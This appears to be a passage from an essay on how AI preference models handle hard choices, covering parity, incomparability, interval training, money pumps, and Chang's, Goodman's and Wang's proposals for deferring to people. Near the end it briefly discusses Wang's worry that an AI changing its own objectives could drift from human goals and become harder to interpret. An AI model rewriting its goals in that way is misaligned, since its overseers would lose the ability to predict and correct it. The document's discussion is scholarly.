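Choosing by a varying weight also affects the small-improvement test. If every weight is equally likely, she picks A over B a third of the time and A+ over B two thirds of the time. The improvement changes her forced answers but doesn't give her a preference. Someone who tosses a coin whenever her utilities disagree would pick A over B half the time, and A+ over B half the time too.

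### Rankings that a person may have

Rabinowicz's account of parity also uses a set of rankings, but his set contains every ranking that a person may rationally have. Responses A and B are on a par if at least one of these rankings places A above B and at least one other places B above A, so either preference is permissible. They are incomparable if no permissible ranking places either above the other or ties them.

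A ranking can put A first, put B first, tie them or leave them unranked. Any non-empty combination of these four could be permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between two options. Parity and incomparability can therefore be represented as different relations.

The sets of utilities above can't represent that difference, because a utility function gives every response a number and so compares every pair. If two utilities disagree about A and B, Benavoli and colleagues call the pair incomparable. Rabinowicz would say that A and B are on a par if those same two utilities are the permissible ones. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the choice of word depends on whether the utilities belong to one person who cannot combine them or to different people who are all reasonable. To represent Rabinowicz's incomparability, a developer would need individual rankings that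 can leave some pairs uncompared.

Preference datasets don't record which preferences are reasonable, so the developer has to judge that to learn which rankings are permissible. Suppose half of the annotators firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. If both views are reasonable, the responses are on a par, but if one group has overlooked something, one response may be better, and the votes are the same in both cases. If a careful, well-informed person firmly prefers A, and her preference is reasonable, then A and B aren't incomparable in Rabinowicz's sense, because at least one permissible ranking has no gap for the pair. A hundred people who can't decide would not show that A and B are incomparable, because a gap can also be permissible for a pair that is on a par.

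### Belief about the relation itself

In *Preference fusion and Condorcet's Paradox under uncertainty*, Zhang, Bouadi and Martin (2017) make incomparability one of the possible answers instead of deriving it from a set of complete rankings. For each pair, people give degrees of belief to four relations: A is better, B is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The method uses belief functions, which can also leave belief uncommitted by assigning it to all four relations as a set, without dividing it among them.

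The person with the letter might put 0.7 on "incomparable" and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Someone who hasn't read the responses would leave everything uncommitted. Someone who finds them equally good would put most of her belief on "equal". A single probability of one half could describe all three people. This representation distinguishes them, but it cannot represent parity.

The later steps lose some of these distinctions. To pick one relation for each pair, Zhang and colleagues divide uncommitted belief equally among the relations it covers, so complete ignorance becomes a belief of one quarter in each relation. If a group's combined preferences form a cycle, the algorithm breaks it by relabelling a pair in the cycle as incomparable. A pair can therefore be labelled incomparable just because the group's preferences were cyclic, even if every member had a complete ranking.

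### Whether training can produce an honest interval

All these representations need a source for their numbers. A developer could try to train a model to output its own interval, using only the annotators' choices as data. This is difficult because each choice is a single A or B, and the training loss has to turn it into a score for the whole interval.

Suppose a model can predict either that P is 0.5 or that P is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. Averaging the two probabilities before taking the logarithmic loss gives both predictions a loss of 0.69, whichever response the annotator picks, so training favors neither. Computing the loss for each probability and then averaging still gives the prediction of 0.5 a loss of 0.69, but gives the spread-out prediction 1.20, again for either response. Training then removes the spread, even when there is little evidence about P.

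Scoring an interval by its ends does not work either. If the loss uses the most favourable probability in the interval, the interval [0, 1] always gets a perfect score. If it uses the least favourable, a single number always does at least as well as any interval containing it.

Two theorems generalize this difficulty. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, prove that no single real-valued score is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts. Under a strictly proper score, honestly reporting the interval would always be the uniquely best report. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the losses proposed for training models to predict a distribution over probabilities do not reward a model for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Developers can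 add a term that rewards wide predictions, but the width then depends on the weight they give that term.

Both results leave open other sources of information, and a second answer to the same question is a good one. Suppose two annotators independently compare the same two comments on the same letter, and the model learns to predict both answers together. If P varies between letters in ways the model can't see, but averages one half, the two answers match with probability

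$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(P).$$

| What is true of the letters | Share who pick A | Two answers match |
|---|---|---|
| P is 0.5 for every letter | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P is 0.1 for half of the letters and 0.9 for the rest | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| P is 0 for half of the letters and 1 for the rest | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The bottom row is the case of the confident and discouraged applicants, which the ensemble could not detect. With one answer per letter, the model learns only that A wins half the time. If it gets two answers per letter, it can also learn, with an ordinary loss, that annotators always agree about a given letter, so the letters must differ in some way the model has not captured. The developer can then look for the missing information or have the chatbot ask the applicant.

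Collecting a second answer doubles the cost of labelling each pair and helps only to identify ignorance. Annotators who toss coins give matching answers half the time, whether they find A and B equally good or cannot compare them. To tell those two cases apart, the developer still needs to collect comparisons with A+ or let annotators accept both responses.

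## When the distinction changes what a system should do

A chatbot asked for comments on a letter has to send something. If nothing beats A+ and nothing beats B, either one seems fine to send, whether the two are equal, on a par or incomparable. On this argument, a developer who knows which options are unbeaten knows everything that matters for action, so the distinction drawn in the earlier sections makes no practical difference.

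Even philosophers who take hard choices seriously accept part of this. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reports in *Ruth Chang* (2026) that Chang thinks it would not be irrational to choose either of two options on a par. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) finds it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. Wang also notes that people have long let ordinary software make decisions for them without requiring it to recognise hard choices.

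The argument works for a single small choice between unbeaten options. But a preference probability of one half doesn't guarantee that the options are unbeaten, and many systems make long sequences of choices.

### The same half, different actions

Of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, half need the blunt comment and half the kind one. Suppose the right comment is worth 1 to an applicant and the wrong one 0. If the chatbot can't tell which applicants need which comment, any mix of the two is worth 0.5 on average, including the 80 to 20 mix it might inherit from its reference policy. If it first asks how the applicant is feeling about the application, and the answers are reliable, the average becomes 1 − c, where c is the value lost by asking. It should ask whenever c is below 0.5.

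Now suppose every applicant finds the comments equally good, and each comment is worth 0.5. The preference probability is still one half and any mix is still worth 0.5, but asking the question now gains nothing and wastes the applicant's time.

The chatbot can decide whether to ask without being certain which case it is in. If there is a 20% chance that the probability of one half comes from missing information of this kind, asking is worth up to 0.1. A one-line question is probably worth the user's trouble for that gain, while a ten-question form probably isn't.

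When answers are noisy, a system should repeat the question. Suppose the person with the letter prefers B but picks A by mistake 40% of the time. One answer matches her preference 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers 68%, and the majority of 25 about 85%. If she has no preference and tosses a coin, 25 answers will still produce a majority for one option, but a second batch of 25 will produce a majority for the other half the time.

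People who disagree need a fair procedure only if they have to share one outcome. If half the population firmly prefers A and half firmly prefers B, a chatbot that answers each person separately should find out which one that person prefers. A university careers office that wants one house style for all its comments has to use something like a vote, a lottery or a negotiation. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, discuss disputes of this sort about what counts as safe. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, they argue that mathematics alone cannot resolve the vagueness in these disputes, and that developers need deliberation and channels for feedback from the people affected.

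When two options are on a par or incomparable, neither more facts nor more answers will settle the choice between them. Wang points out that a panel of ethicists could agree, with full certainty, that no single set of weights on their values is correct. The choice would still be hard, even though they had no uncertainty to reduce through research and no disagreement to settle by a vote.

| Reason for the half | What the system should do | What can go wrong if it just picks |
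|---|---|---|
| Indifference | pick either, without asking | nothing |
| Ignorance | gather the missing information, if it is worth the cost | many people get the wrong option |
| Noise | repeat the question | it overrides a real preference |
| Disagreement | serve people separately, or use a fair procedure | one side loses without a say |
| Conflict | set out the considerations and allow time | it cuts short a decision the person was still making |
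| Parity or incomparability | pick if little is at stake, otherwise let the person decide | it takes a decision that was the person's to make |

Chang would split the last row. In *Human in the Loop!*, she calls a coin flip intrinsically permissible if it is permitted by the relation between the options rather than by an outside reason such as saving time. She thinks coin flips are always intrinsically permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, and never under parity. A person may still choose either of two options on a par, but she has to make the choice herself rather than leave it to a coin. A chatbot that sends A 80% of the time because its reference policy did leaves the choice to a weighted coin.

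If Chang is right, the opening argument fails even for a single choice. Wang disagrees, and sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona. Wang's view seems more plausible for comments on a letter, since the applicant can always ask for another version. A system also cannot tell from choices between responses whether two options are on a par or incomparable, so it could follow Chang's rule only if somebody told it which relation held.

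### A sequence of swaps

Suppose an assistant has learned the unranked table correctly and revises its comments over several rounds. In each round it compares the current version with a new one and accepts the new one if the preference probability is at least one half.

| Current version | New version | P(new over current) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | B | 0.5 | accept |
| B | A | 0.5 | accept |

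The assistant started with A+ and now has A, although A+ beats A 90% of the time. Neither swap looked like a mistake. If each round offers one of the two versions the assistant doesn't hold, with equal probability, it will hold A in a sixth of the rounds in the long run, even though it never swaps A+ directly for A.

If the assistant would also pay a small fee to get A+ back, it can end up where it started, but with less money, and the round can begin again. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines a money pump as a case in which a decision-maker pays a fee and returns to a position it has already been in.

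The same rule is safe with the equal table, because B beats A+ only 10% of the time and the assistant rejects the first swap. The rule is also safe with any Bradley–Terry model, because an accepted swap never lowers the score. That includes the model fitted to the unranked table, but only because the fit wrongly ranks A+ above B and B above A. In this case, the rule is unsafe with the model that represents the person's preferences accurately.

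One remedy is to accept a new version only if its probability is above one half. The assistant then keeps A+ when offered B. But if estimation errors raise both probabilities from one half to 0.501, it accepts both swaps again, so it needs some margin above one half. A strict rule can also miss improvements. If the assistant starts with A and can reach A+ only through B, it refuses the first swap and never reaches A+.

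A better remedy is for the assistant to keep a list of the versions it has given up and refuse any new version that is clearly worse than one of them. It may swap A+ for B, but it then refuses A because it has already given up A+. It can still go from A to B to A+, since nothing it gives up is better than what it gets.

The drawback is that the assistant's decision now depends on its history. An assistant that began with A+ and swapped it for B will refuse A, while one that began with B will accept A. The past matters, even though A+ is gone in either case and A is no worse than B, because the assistant is trying to avoid a bad sequence, and going from A+ to A is bad even if each step is defensible. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, which the 2013 paper develops, similarly lets earlier plans constrain later decisions. It concerns people who depart from expected utility under uncertainty,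 not people with gaps in their rankings, but it also shows how consistency over time can avoid dominated outcomes.

A developer can use the memory rule without knowing why two of the values are one half. Suppose the unranked table comes from the two groups in the earlier section, one that ranks B first and A last, and one that ranks A+ first and B last. The first group likes the swap from A+ to B and dislikes the swap from B to A, and the second group has the opposite preference about each swap. The memory rule also prevents this outcome, in which both groups end up with A even though everybody ranks it below A+. The rule needs the right value for all three pairs, which a general preference model can supply, and a record of past swaps, which can be a short list.

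### Chang's proposal to hand hard choices to people

In The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), Chang objects that current AI always ranks one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. She proposes a fourth output, parity, for which the system defers to a human, and calls this the parity model of AI.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how a hiring system might handle parity. The system compares candidates on criteria people have specified. When two candidates are on a par, it flags the choice, and the hiring committee discusses which values matter most. The committee's answer decides the case and changes how the algorithm treats later candidates.

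Chang uses her account of commitment to explain what the committee adds when either candidate would have been a reasonable choice. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang said that people facing a hard choice either commit or drift. Someone who commits puts herself behind some feature of an option and so makes that option more valuable. Someone who drifts chooses an option on purpose but without taking that stand, so the options stay on a par.

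Suppose the applicant decides to become someone who can take hard criticism. On Chang's view, this gives her a reason to choose A that she didn't have before, and the reason also applies to her next letter. A chatbot might correctly predict from her past messages what she would decide. But if she never makes the decision, the reason doesn't exist, and a chatbot that acts on its prediction will keep sending blunt comments to someone who has made no such commitment. Chang therefore thinks that even accurate predictions cannot replace the person's own commitment.

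Cherwell's interviewer suggested to Chang that a system without parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang replied by comparing the system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of their choices need be bad, but a child who always goes along with them gives up part of her agency. The comparison is persuasive for careers and marriages. It is much weaker for a single set of comments on a letter, but somewhat stronger if the same chatbot decides, over several years, how a person hears about her mistakes. That would be a reason for the chatbot to ask her once and remember the answer, but not to interrupt her every time.

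The proposal also needs a way to recognise hard choices, and preference data are a poor source for it because a learned probability of one half can have many causes. The recruitment design partly avoids this problem because it starts from stated criteria rather than pairwise choices. The Faculty of Law says that traditional rule-based systems might suit the design for that reason. The design would be harder to apply to a chatbot that has learned from millions of comparisons.

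Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes have a grant for the project, which the UK's AI Security Institute lists as "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". The Faculty of Law describes a one-year project with simplified "toy" models and a prototype app that helps people identify and work through their own hard choices. There appears to be no published working implementation of the Parity Model, or published test of whether it recognises hard choices correctly.

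Published criticism is also scarce. The most detailed is in an appendix to Wang's paper, which objects that Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means. Wang also objects to defining hard choices by the reasons a person has, because current AI systems don't respond to reasons. The most serious complaint seems to be that Chang doesn't explain why machines must recognise hard choices when older software never had to, since "humans face hard choices, so aligned machines should too" doesn't show that anything goes wrong when they don't. Wang's claim that Chang offers no constructive proposal seems too harsh, because Chang's chapter proposes that machines recognise hard choices and involve people, although it doesn't say how to engineer this.

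In a blog post, Stephen Downes objects that AI doesn't assume there are only two possibilities, and that deep learning systems weigh many complex ones. This doesn't quite answer Chang's point, because a system can weigh many considerations and still have to reduce the result to a single number.

### Goodman's limit

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, accepts Chang's account of parity but draws a more restrictive conclusion, that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. The argument for "cannot" is roughly that machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. One number can only be greater than, smaller than or equal to another. Options on a par stand in none of these relations, so on this argument no objective function can represent them.

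This is a good argument against a reward model that scores responses, but it is less convincing against machine learning in general. The number that training minimises ranks versions of the model, and it need not rank the options. For example, a general preference model is trained to minimise a single number, the cross-entropy loss, and can still store the unranked table.

Goodman's second argument doesn't depend on scores. If people create some of their reasons by committing, their preferences may not be settled until they choose. A system that infers a person's values from past behaviour, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed, would then be looking for preferences that don't exist yet. More observations would not help, which again distinguishes this case from ignorance.

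The argument that AI should not resolve such choices rests on an example about fairness in hiring. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. An algorithm that selects exactly the qualified people satisfies equalized odds, which requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for both sexes. But it selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. The developer could select 45 people from each group, but then 15 qualified men would lose their places to 15 unqualified women. With these numbers, the only rules that satisfy both definitions select qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which makes them useless for hiring.

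Goodman thinks that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them. Goodman calls delegating such a decision to AI not only impossible but "unconscionable". The case for keeping people in charge is strong, because the choice affects thousands of applicants and somebody should answer for it. But that case doesn't depend much on parity. If the definitions were incomparable, or if people merely disagreed about them, an employer should still not let an algorithm pick one unnoticed.

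Goodman also says that hard choices can be small, and gives choosing between the Beatles and the Rolling Stones as an example. Making that choice for a playlist doesn't require a moral agent. So we can't use parity alone to decide which decisions to keep for people. We also have to ask what is at stake and who is responsible.

### When nobody is available to ask

Wang's paper, presented at a 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing, separates two problems. The identification problem is that systems built as optimisers cannot distinguish options that are on a par or incomparable from equal ones. The resolution problem is what a system should do once it has identified a hard choice.

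Scores can't identify hard choices, for the reasons already given. Some systems instead look for Pareto optimal options, which no other option beats on one objective without losing on another. Wang argues that this doesn't identify hard choices either. Comment A is more thorough and B is kinder, so neither rules out the other. But if a note that says only "Lovely letter!" is kinder still, it is also Pareto optimal, although it is plainly a worse comment.

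Wang thinks keeping a human in the loop is often impractical. The planning software in a self-driving car picks a new path many times a second. If it did so ten times a second and only one choice in a thousand were hard, the driver would get a question every 100 seconds, usually too late to answer it. Wang expects similar trouble in algorithmic trading, healthcare and the military. This is a serious limit on Chang's proposal, but people can make some of these decisions in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules, discarded those that did worse than some alternative on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The chosen rule can then rank patients as soon as a liver arrives.

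To identify hard choices, Wang explores an ensemble of reward models that give the objectives slightly different weights. Wang assumes that several sets of weights are permissible and none is uniquely correct, so this ensemble, unlike those in the previous section, doesn't represent uncertainty about the right weights. If all the models score the same option higher, the system prefers that option. If they all score the options equally, the system is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard.

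Suppose A leads by 0.8 on thoroughness, B leads by 0.8 on kindness, and the permissible weights on thoroughness run from 0.4 to 0.6. A's overall lead then runs from −0.16 to 0.16, so A is ahead in some models and B in others. An improvement to A that adds 0.05 to its lead in every model still leaves B ahead in some models, as the small-improvement test requires. An improvement of 0.2 puts A ahead in all of them.

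Wang presents this as a conceptual exploration and doesn't test it. The system could report a hard choice between two drafts that hardly differ. If A and B differ by only 0.04 on each objective, A's lead runs from −0.008 to 0.008, and the models again rank them differently. The system would need a second test for whether the differences are large enough to matter, like the valence threshold in Flanigan and Si's model. Somebody also has to decide which weights are permissible, a value judgement that forced choices don't reveal.

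Wang suggests that a system that has identified a hard choice could defer to a person, pick arbitrarily, or change its own objectives until it has a preference. People do something like the last when they reconsider what they want. According to Wang, no existing AI can do this in a comparable way, because even systems that modify their own rewards work within frameworks that people designed for human purposes. Wang is also unsure whether anyone should build an AI that can, since its goals might move away from ours and its decisions would be harder to interpret. The main argument for building one is accountability. If we ever hold a system responsible for a hard choice, it would seem odd for it to have chosen at random. Wang calls this a big "if" and doesn't decide whether such a system should be built.

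Wang acknowledges that language models are a complication, because they can already describe a choice as hard and list the considerations on each side. Wang regards this as playing the role of a decision-maker rather than making a choice. That difference hardly matters for the person with the letter, because the decision is hers and the chatbot only has to detect when to offer it to her.

A developer might teach a chatbot to do this with an ordinary preference function. Let C be a short reply that asks whether she wants a thorough critique or a few encouraging suggestions. If people prefer C to each of A and B 70% of the time, Nash learning without a penalty will always produce C when choosing among these three responses, although the function still assigns a probability of one half to A being preferred to B and contains no label for parity. The method's success would depend on the annotators,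 who might mark C down because it doesn't comment on the letter, or reward questions so generously that the chatbot also asks people who don't care.
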